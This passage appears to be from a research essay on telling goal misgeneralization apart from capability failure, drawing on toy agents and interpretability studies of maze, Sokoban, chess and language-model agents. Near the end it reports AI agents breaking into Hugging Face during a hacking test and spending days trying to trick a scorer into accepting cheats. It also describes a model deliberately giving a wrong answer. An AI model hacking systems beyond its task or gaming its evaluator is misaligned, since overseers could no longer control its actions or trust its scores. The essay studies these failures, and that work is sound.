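The exchange was part of a wider dispute about whether to define the problem by optimization. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* recommends continuing to talk about goals, which they consider a less theory-laden term than optimizers. Another suggestion there is to call a network a mesa-optimizer if we can interpret it as having goals from the intentional stance, whether or not it searches. The lander would probably qualify, but this wouldn't help with the collapse argument, because an observer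 taking that stance can attribute either goal to it.

### What did red stand for?

According to the collapse argument, red "stood for" the pad in training. It certainly did for anyone watching, but it is less clear that it did for the lander, and the program doesn't help answer this. Barnett's code names its three conditions by where the red ground is, so by his labels the lander is right every time. If a programmer renamed them by where the pad is, the program would behave identically, but a reader would say that it makes a mistake at the crater.

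One philosophical theory would settle such questions by looking at an internal state's history. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this theory in a review of research on the internal workings of language models. On this theory, a state can acquire the function of representing something through a process that selects it for its effects. If a state has the function of representing X but becomes active in response to Y, it is in error. Training is such a process, so the internal states of a trained network can be in error in this sense.

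Applied to the lander, the theory allows two accounts of the same history. Training rewarded landing on pads, and the colour detector survived because it led the lander to them, so its function may be to represent pads, in which case the lander seems to have made a mistake. But one could also say that the detector survived by detecting red, and that red ground happened to be where the pads were.

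If we choose pads because they earned the reward, we have to treat CoinRun the same way. The agent's response to the end of the level survived training because the coin was there, so running to the end of a level without a coin would also be a mistake about the coin. Every proxy that training favoured because it led to the intended goal would then misrepresent that goal, and almost no cases of goal misgeneralization would be left. The theory may well be right about representation, but it doesn't give us a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

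### Does more information help?

Offering help can expose a mistake in other policies, but it doesn't settle the lander's case. Barnett says we can't expect the lander to correct itself as it gains knowledge, since its failure isn't purely one of knowledge. But the lander has no rule that mentions flags, so it would ignore them whatever it wanted. Its failure to correct itself is therefore not evidence that it wants red ground, and the two descriptions still predict the same actions.

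They stop doing so if the policy has a little more to work with. Suppose we add a fourth rule, which steers the lander to the space between two flags. The lander now faces a red crater on one side and a blue pad with flags on the other. The programmer has to decide which rule takes priority:

- If the flags take priority, the lander goes to the pad. It uses red only when it has nothing better to go on. When it lands in a red crater with no flags in view, "it took the crater for a pad" is a good description, because showing it the flags would have changed what it did.
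- If red takes priority, the lander goes to the crater with the real pad in plain view. "It wants red ground" is then the better description.

Both versions consist only of rules, and neither represents an aim. So the two descriptions predict the same actions for Barnett's lander because it responds to a single cue, not because it is made of heuristics.

The same problem can still arise with other cues. If someone put flags around a crater, we would have to ask whether the lander wants the pad or the flags. But with each further cue that can correct the others, "it wants the pad" predicts more of what the lander does and "it wants red ground" predicts less. Dennett made a similar point about people, whose activities are so varied that few interpretations fit them well.

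### Crashing and landing in the wrong place

The conclusion of the collapse argument is too strong even for the lander with three rules. In stronger gravity, the lander crashes because its thruster settings no longer work. With a red crater, it lands gently in the wrong place because the colour detector picks the wrong ground, although the thruster settings work perfectly. One can tell these failures apart without deciding what the lander's goal is.

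The distinction between a wrong goal and a mistake about the target disappears. This is a problem for classification only because people disagree about whether recognizing the target is part of the capability. Someone who thinks competent landing includes finding the pad will call the crater landing a capability failure, while someone who thinks competence only involves flying will call it goal misgeneralization.

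We can use Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test to decide between these judges. Its result depends on how the policy is built, so something in the policy is relevant to the type of failure, although it isn't an aim.

### Are trained networks made of heuristics?

Barnett wrote his lander's rules by hand, but some trained networks also seem to rely on heuristics. The collapse argument would matter much less if training never produced anything like his rules.

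The most detailed evidence concerns arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of individual parts of a model with activity from a different prompt and observed how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely.

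Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts where that pattern applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. They acknowledge that they looked for patterns that humans can recognise, which may not be the ones most important to the model's computation.

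On average, prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more of the relevant neurons than prompts it got right, but together these neurons pushed less strongly toward the correct answer. This is plainly a capability failure, since nobody would say that the model wanted a different number. A policy made of heuristics can therefore fail in a way that is clearly one kind and not the other. The two kinds become indistinguishable only if the policy, by following its cues, also competently reaches an outcome other than the intended one.

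In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits to study how it extends what it has learned to new tasks. It predicted the paths of planets very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. After a small amount of further training on the gravitational forces behind those orbits, it predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and varied from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned heuristics for particular tasks rather than Newton's laws.

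They found something similar with networks trained on the board game Othello. When these networks learned a new task from a few examples, they tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next rather than the position on the board. A network like this may treat two different positions alike because they allow the same moves. The lander treats craters and pads alike for much the same reason, since training never required it to tell them apart.

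Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel, apparently without central control. Networks can learn general procedures. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers as one adds hours on a clock) first memorised its examples and later developed a general method. But other mechanisms can override such procedures. Some models contain a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of a syllogism, but when mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content override it, the model rejects valid arguments about implausible things.

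This last failure fits neither category comfortably. The model can follow the logic, so it is odd to call the failure a lack of capability. Saying that the model has the goal of endorsing plausible sentences only restates which mechanism was stronger. It would be more useful to find out what makes one mechanism stronger than the other.

None of these experiments involved an agent pursuing something over many steps, and the models were much weaker than today's best. The experiments are fairly good evidence that training can produce networks that work by heuristics, but they don't show that the most capable agents work that way.

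### Drives that balanced only in training

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares applies the idea of an upset balance to goals. He imagines two AI systems that behave the same way in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers, and listen to them when they need it.

One AI cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each human in a cell and fills them with opiates. The other AI never cared about happiness, but its other drives, such as desires for energy and memory, happened to produce pleasant behaviour in training. When its situation and abilities change, the balance between those drives changes too, and it spends its time on things that have little to do with anyone's happiness.

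A toy calculation, not from Soares, shows how this could happen without any change in the drives. Suppose an AI values a laugh at 3 points and a unit of energy at 1 point. In training, an hour of telling jokes produces one laugh and an hour of collecting energy produces two units, so it tells jokes. Later it becomes able to collect 100 units an hour, so it stops telling jokes. The AI's greater capability caused this failure.

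Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" for both systems, and especially for the one with many drives, which he compares to primates that invent condoms. Those primates never had a concept of reproductive fitness guiding what they did, so they can't have extended one wrongly to a new situation. Greater intelligence won't solve the problem on its own either. A language model can already explain that drugging everyone isn't what people mean by happiness. Soares says the difficulty is making the AI pursue what it understands. This matters for the test of providing information, because an AI that fully understands the correction and carries on regardless was probably not making a mistake.

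The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the term in the comments. He uses "generalization" to mean only that an agent receives updates in some situations and then acts in others. He judges the "mis" by the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says that her software did the wrong thing without meaning that it failed by its own standards. Another commenter replied that the word still suggests a natural correct generalization, and proposed "malgeneralization", though it might sound like malice.

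Byrnes's defence seems sound, and it means the word "misgeneralization" doesn't presuppose an agent with goals. But the defence doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of failure. A lander that crashes and one that settles in a crater have both done the wrong thing by the programmer's standard. The difference between them has to come from the words "capability" and "goal".

Langosco separately objected that the opiate case isn't goal misgeneralization. If the designers rewarded the AI for making people happy, and it makes them happy with drugs, it is doing well on the training objective, and the objective was wrong. Another commenter thought this depends on whether people in cells full of opiates really are happy. If so, we need a view about happiness to classify the failure, and we can't get one by studying the AI.

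A commenter also asked whether Soares's two systems are really different. On this view, having one wrong concept is a special case of having a mixture of drives, and there may be no fact about whether a system has "one clean goal" or several. The toy AI supports this because its two drives fit in a single formula, 3 × laughs + energy.

The difference still matters for prediction and repair. The AI with the wrong concept of happiness goes wrong in unusual cases, such as when drugs become an option. The AI with drives for laughs and energy can go wrong in an ordinary conversation if energy has become easier to get. To tell the two failures apart, a judge could make another resource easy to get while changing nothing about people. If the AI then loses interest in cheering people up, the problem is the balance of its drives. Repair means correcting the first AI's concept of happiness and getting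 the second to care about happiness in the first place.

### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Carlsmith makes a broader distinction in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. An AI is cleanly goal-directed if its cognition divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine includes the AI's model of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. An AI is messily goal-directed if its apparent pursuit of goals comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, which makes it hard to tell its goals from its beliefs or abilities.

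Carlsmith relates this to "sphex-ish" behaviour, named after a digger wasp known for repeating its routines mechanically. Such behaviour looks purposeful but stops serving its apparent purpose if the inputs change a little. He considers sphex-ishness a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person given an unfamiliar task will often work out a decent way to do it, but the same person may take a cookie while walking past the jar without having decided to.

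Advanced AI systems might be similar. Varied environments favour explicit reasoning, but the need to work quickly within a narrow range favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though those instincts would fail with cryptocurrency. Similarly, AlphaStar, an AI trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others.

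The idea of a surviving capability with a wrong goal fits clean systems best. Alice's flight assistant is a clean system, with its three weights as the goal slot. In a messy system, a new goal may require changes to habits and patterns of attention throughout the network, so the system might fail the quick-tuning test even though it has most of the skills the intended task requires.

Values can also affect how well a system performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and pity will distract Bob however hard he tries. A supervisor who saw only the results would think Bob was less capable. One could call this a capability failure,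 since Bob is trying his best, or a goal failure, since his compassion slows him down. Both descriptions seem true, and more information about Bob would only confirm both, unlike in the lander case.

One can also refuse the question altogether. Carlsmith describes someone who says only that a trained model is "a policy" that reliably gets high reward on the training distribution. This person doesn't predict what the model will do elsewhere, or assume that its behaviour across new situations will be directed at the same end. The position is consistent, but someone who takes it can't predict a goal failure in advance. Carlsmith himself assumes for most of his report that the models are goal-directed enough to generalize competently. He also lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that thinking about alignment could be substantially misguided, and recommends asking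 whether any category in a classification of goals fits a given model.

Ants, landers and farm workers might suggest that the distinction is generally hopeless. It works much better for a system that plans.

### When a better model of the world makes things worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a policy with two learned parts to explain why the distinction is useful. One part is a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each next state from the previous state and action. The other is a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which gives the probability of each reward in a state. The policy uses the first to predict where possible plans lead and the second to evaluate those plans.

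In rough outline, PlaNet, an agent from 2018, estimates the current state from its observations and generates many sequences of actions for the next few steps. It predicts where each sequence leads, adds up the expected rewards, and refines its plans in favour of the sequences that score well.

Improving the transition model will usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a consistent bias, the same improvement may make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy gets better at planning for the wrong thing. Suppose a version of the lander that plans has a reward model that favours red ground and a transition model that is wrong about gravity. It crashes on the way to the crater. If we correct only the transition model, it reaches the crater every time. It still crashes if we correct only the reward model, though now on its way to the right place.

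The collapse argument still partly applies to the planner. Its reward model falsely forecasts a reward at the crater, so one could say that the planner wants reward and is mistaken about where to find it. But the choice between calling the fault a wrong goal and calling it a false forecast no longer matters much for the repair, because either way the fault is in the reward model, and a better transition model won't fix it.

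Barnett's original lander, with its three rules, has something similar. Better thruster settings would land it in the crater more reliably, and a better detector would bring it to the pad. So the argument of Ngo and colleagues works as a test even on some policies without a represented goal. One improves the part that gets things done and checks whether the unwanted outcome becomes more frequent. The test doesn't work on the agent that memorised a list of moves through a maze, because that agent has no such part.

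Ngo and colleagues want to apply the distinction more widely than this, including to single networks without a separate reward model. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A policy may have several such goals, some intended and some not, which interact in complicated ways in new situations. This definition covers an AI with a mixture of drives if it makes plans to satisfy them, but not the lander, which predicts nothing. How far existing networks meet the definition depends on their internals.

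The table compares the planning lander, the lander with three rules, the AI that values laughs and energy (assuming it plans), and the maze agent with the memorised path. The columns use the three meanings of "has a goal" from the beginning, and the last column adds Shah and colleagues' condition that the intended capability survives.

| Policy and failure | Is there an internal goal? | Is it better described as an agent or as a rule? | Does it do another task well, with the intended capability intact? |
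|---|---|---|---|
| Planner lands in the red crater | Yes, red ground, so goal misgeneralization | Probably as an agent, because it changes its plans when conditions change | Yes, if retraining the reward model is quick, so goal misgeneralization |
| Lander with three rules lands in the red crater | No, so not goal misgeneralization, although it flies competently | As a rule, if the judge considers rules about colour, so not goal misgeneralization | Yes, if a little tuning sends it to blue pads, so goal misgeneralization |
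| Mixture of drives collects energy and stops telling jokes | Yes, two drives, neither of them for happiness, so goal misgeneralization | Probably as an agent, unless a short rule predicts how it collects energy | Yes, if a little tuning restores the jokes, so goal misgeneralization |
| Memorised path leads to the old corner | No, so not goal misgeneralization | As a rule, if the judge considers lists of moves, but otherwise perhaps as an agent | No, because it must learn each new route from scratch, so a capability failure |

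## Looking inside the network for a goal

The planning lander is an invented example, and its internal goal is part of the description. To show that a trained network has such a goal, a researcher needs evidence that something in the network represents a target, that the network uses that representation when choosing actions, and that changing it redirects the policy in a predictable way.

Redirection is the most convincing of these. Damaging almost any part of a network changes what the policy does, so if the policy starts to wander after an edit, we learn only that it relied on the edited part. If it instead goes to a new place that the researcher picked in advance, the edited part probably helps set its destination.

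### Reading and editing activations

A network turns an observation into an action by computing many intermediate values, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from the activations, such as which way the agent will push a box. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the same kind of probe does much worse when trained on the raw observation, the network has probably computed the information itself.

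A network may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), probes could decode the opponent's future moves from a chess network, but editing the activations gave no conclusive evidence that this information influenced the network's choice of move.

Editing means changing activations while the network is running. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those the network computed for a different input. In steering, they add a vector to the activations. For example, adding wₖ to g moves the activations towards values that the probe classifies as k. If the action changes as predicted, the network was using the information.

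A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so one that locates cheese won't show whether the network also represents the location of a corner.

### The maze and the cheese

The best-known search for a goal inside a misgeneralizing agent used another network from Langosco and colleagues. The network controls a mouse in a maze and was rewarded in training when the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

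Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two fork. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the network hadn't lost the ability to find it. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter even though the mouse can't walk through walls.

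They then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. They picked out 11 channels by eye that had high values at the position of the cheese, and tested these channels by replacing their values with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the decision largely, but apparently not only, through the position of the cheese.

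A second measurement, averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, was less impressive. The same kind of replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only in the channels Mini and colleagues had picked, but they concede that the result is somewhat weaker than it should be if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. Most squares don't involve a choice between cheese and corner, which may be why the numbers are so small.

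Finally, they tried to send the mouse to places they chose. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value often made the mouse go towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, even though there are 32,768 activations at that point in the network. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right.

They scored each target by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even with a probability of 0.695 at each step, a mouse would complete a 20-step path without a detour only about once in 1,400 attempts. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

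### A goal or a location?

These edits may have changed what the mouse was after, or only where it took the cheese to be. If someone moves the coffee machine and tells you, you will walk to a different room, but you will still want coffee.

Another experiment by Mini and colleagues suggests that their edits were mostly of the second kind. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding the vector had no effect, though it should have made the mouse keener if the vector stood for how much the mouse wants cheese. Mini and colleagues think subtraction probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that spot.

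They also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the open squares reached further up. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner. They suggest the vector raises the priority of going there, but it might also act like information that the way to the corner is open. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

So the network represents the cheese's position and uses it, which is good evidence that cheese is one of its targets. It is less clear why the network heads for the cheese, or why it sometimes heads for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals and represents them redundantly. Such a network is closer to Carlsmith's messy systems than to a system with a goal slot.

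### Fitting a reward afterwards

One could still try to describe the mouse as maximizing a single reward. Turner, who proposed and supervised the maze project, argued in an online discussion that this is nearly always possible after the fact and therefore doesn't explain much. He was arguing against the assumption that training picks a goal at random from all those compatible with the training reward. Such a goal has to agree with the reward in the training mazes, but in other mazes it can reward anything, for instance only standing in the bottom-left square. Very few of these goals would send the mouse to either the cheese or the top right in new mazes, so its actual behavior would be very unlikely if the assumption were true.

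Turner had made a different prediction before seeing the results. He expected the mouse to be drawn to things that had obviously gone together with reward, so it would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese once there, and would sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. This prediction is clearly better, but it is loose, because he didn't say how often the mouse would choose the cheese. Other participants in the discussion asked for a more formal statement. The person who had made the assumption replied that it was meant to predict only whether agents would seek power, not how they would behave in general.

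A single reward function might still describe the mouse's behaviour neatly. The maze researchers suggested one that gives the mouse more value the closer it is to the top right, plus a fixed amount for being on the cheese. They also supposed that the mouse prefers value sooner and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this account would fit the data when properly compared, but thought it deserved serious consideration. Turner's argument doesn't rule it out, because he objected to choosing among the compatible goals at random. A rule that favoured simple goals, or goals concerning things that appear in the maze, could do much better than random choice. As in the corridor example, much depends on how the observer weights the candidates.

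### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Researchers have found clearer internal structure in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody gave the agent a model of how the game works or a planning procedure, but it played well enough to make people suspect that it had learned to plan.

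Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved a box. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, and in some levels a short but impossible route was replaced by a longer one that worked.

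To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and steer the agent, or a box, onto the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

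| Edited layer | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect, which shows why such experiments need a control. Even so, this is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent. The edits changed the agent's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets, as it had to for an attempt to count. The experiment therefore identified the means the agent uses without changing the end it reaches.

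Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, come closer to finding a goal. Instead of relying on probes, they inspected each of the 96 channels in a network of the same design, along with the weights that connect them. In 59 channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Some weights start a path at each box and another at each target, and others extend the paths square by square until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

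Wiping the memory in the path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Directly editing the box channels changed the next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the equivalent probe. For the channels that track the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

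Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers repair a capability without changing the target. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. By multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level, which needs longer paths.

Taufeeque and colleagues go on to claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and that its objective isn't quite the one it trained on. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher. But the path channels don't represent length at all. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to its target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

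Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a learned value that differs from the reward, which makes it a harmless case of a wrong goal. But one could just as well say that the agent wants short solutions and makes a mistake because its search takes the first path it completes. The question that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about behaviour therefore also applies to the network's internals, even though this network is among the best understood of its size. The question matters much less here, because anyone who knows the mechanism can say when the agent will take the long way and which weights to change.

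### Solved puzzles with the wrong answer

A network can also contain the right answer and give a different one. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a network to propose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) showed that this network looks ahead in some positions. Their evidence was that the squares to which pieces will move later in the best line of play have an unusually large effect on the move it chooses now.

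In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, for each of the network's 15 layers, the move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the winning move at a middle layer but ended up choosing a different one. With so many layers, some of these correct moves could be luck. But when the team repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 such puzzles, the network was looking ahead much as it does in the puzzles it gets right.

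The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its later layers leaned increasingly towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. As with the actor and critic in CoinRun, two parts of the system gave conflicting results. The part that estimates the chance of winning rated the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

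The internal evidence makes it very unlikely, in most of these puzzles, that the network couldn't find the winning line, though someone who looked only at the moves might conclude that. It doesn't follow that the network has the goal of playing safe. Safe play usually helps to win, and a habit of playing safe doesn't become a goal just because it overrides calculation too often. The evidence does show where to intervene, since better look-ahead would not help much if later layers override it.

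### A language model looking for a square

Game-playing networks are small and have layouts that match their boards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies both kinds of test to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

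The experimenters tested the model on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with six densities of walls, using ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, and on the largest, 78.7%. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. We would expect these results if the model is trying to reach the goal but is less capable on harder grids.

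The experimenters then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The experimenters conjecture that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the key is a proxy that competes with the instructions.

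For the internal part, they trained probes to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open or outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a small neural network 75.7%. The resulting maps are blurry. On average, they place the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they show walls poorly.

The experimenters then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map decoded from its network. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. A judge needs exactly this distinction, but the evidence for it is rather weak. Across all moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real grid explained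 the model's moves better. If the decoded map matched the model's internal picture of the grid, it should have explained them better than the real grid did. The probe probably introduced some of the map's errors. The experimenters got better results by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

The results of editing and probing differed more sharply. The experimenters took pairs of grids that called for different moves and patched activations from one into the other. In 456 attempts, patching a single layer never changed the model's move. Patching all layers at once did change it, but doing this at the positions where the model reads the grid is not very different from showing it the other grid. So probes can easily read the goal's position at layers where changing it doesn't affect the move. The experimenters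 think the information is spread over many layers, and they may be right. But until someone finds an edit that works, the probes show only that the model has the information, not that it uses the copy they read to choose its moves.

The timing of the reading matters too. After the model had reasoned in writing about its move, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A judge who looked only after the reasoning might think that the model had barely represented the goal.

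The probes also did not help with the most suspicious behaviour. None of their five labels was for a key, so the probes could not show whether the model was treating the key as a target.

### Written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, reading that text seems to be an easier way to find out what goal it is pursuing. The text comes before the action and influences it, so it is more than a commentary. In the grid experiments, the model's move was almost certain by the time it had finished writing.

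Reading the model's written reasoning can help explain a failure. When the same experimenters hid parts of the grid, the model kept doubling back and walking towards dead ends. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned the moves it had already made. The model seems to have lacked a skill, and nothing here suggests that it had a different destination.

Inferring a motive is harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators judged that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. "Seemed" and "primarily" are reasonable hedges, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators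 examined were spoofed, according to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Even a transcript that accurately records an agent's reasoning may not reveal its final goal. Understanding a scorer is useful for getting a high score, cheating, or finding out what the task is. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes attempts over several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, which suggests that understanding it was a means to something else. The text may therefore be good evidence of what the agents were trying to do next without showing why they were doing it.

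Written reasoning can be tested much as activations can. Researchers can change a stated aim in the text, let the model continue, and see whether its actions change to match. If they don't, the stated aim probably had little influence on them.

### Does one still need a candidate goal?

Almost every finding here began with a guess about what to look for. Mini and colleagues looked for cheese, Bush and colleagues for the directions of boxes, and the grid experimenters for five kinds of square. Taufeeque and colleagues relied least on guesses because they examined every channel, but they still had to recognise what each one did, and they could not label 21 of the 96. Rajcic and Søgaard also reasonably worry that a goal detector may not work on another system. The Sokoban channels are readable partly because the network is laid out like the board, and a language model has no such layout.

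Evidence from inside the network can still show that a guess about its goal was wrong when behaviour might not. Only the path channels revealed that the Sokoban agent doesn't track how many steps it takes. Anyone watching it would have said that it wanted to solve the level in few steps. Similarly, the middle layers of the chess network showed that it had found the winning move, when the natural explanation was that it had missed it. An observer still has to interpret what is inside the network, but has more evidence to check the interpretation against.

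It therefore helps to first list the rival goals and what each predicts for a particular edit, then look for all of them. The maze study shows how easily a goal can be left out. The puzzle was why the mouse runs to the corner, but the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found track the cheese, the goal the designers intended.

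## Sorting failures without naming a goal

Shah has remarked that a language model in strange circumstances still looks competent in some respects, but behaves so oddly that he and his colleagues had trouble attributing any simple goal to it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case of this sort. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, a multiple-choice question about viruses and told it to answer with only one letter. They also told it that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon and a wrong one would prevent it. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

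Perhaps Gemma "wanted" both to refuse and to follow the format instruction, and gave the wrong letter with an explanation as a compromise. In that case, the explanation did what Gemma "wanted". Or perhaps Gemma "wanted" to deceive the user but couldn't suppress the explanation, though a larger model might have. In that case, revealing the truth was a capability failure.

We know less about the drives of language models than about those of animals, and the paper gives two more reasons why such questions are hard. A model's beliefs depend far more on context than an animal's do, and in a conversation its only actions are its statements, so we can't observe it acting against what it says. The paper considers measuring only behaviour, without reference to beliefs or goals. According to the paper, this might be more fruitful in practice, though the result wouldn't strictly be a deception detector.

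A judge could try the same with failures, by measuring how much harm a policy does, how consistent its errors are, which cues it follows, or how far it falls short of the best possible score. A hypothetical warehouse shows what each of these can do. A robot has to carry each parcel to whichever of four bays is on the label. It gains 1 point for the right bay and loses 1 for a wrong one. In training, a lamp always shone above the right bay. Afterwards, the lamp always shines above a wrong bay, and the labels come in a new typeface. Three robots fail in different ways:

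- The lamp robot goes to the lamp every time, although it can read the new labels perfectly well.
- The misreading robot ignores the lamp, but takes every 1 for a 2, every 2 for a 3, every 3 for a 4 and every 4 for a 1.
- The guessing robot can't make out the labels and picks a bay at random.

Most people would say that the lamp robot has the wrong goal and that the other two have lost a capability.

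### Doing worse than chance

A judge tests for harm by comparing the policy's average score on the intended task with the scores of a random policy and an idle one. This comparison singled out the agent that followed the anti-expert. The judge needs to know what the designers wanted but doesn't need to attribute a goal to the policy.

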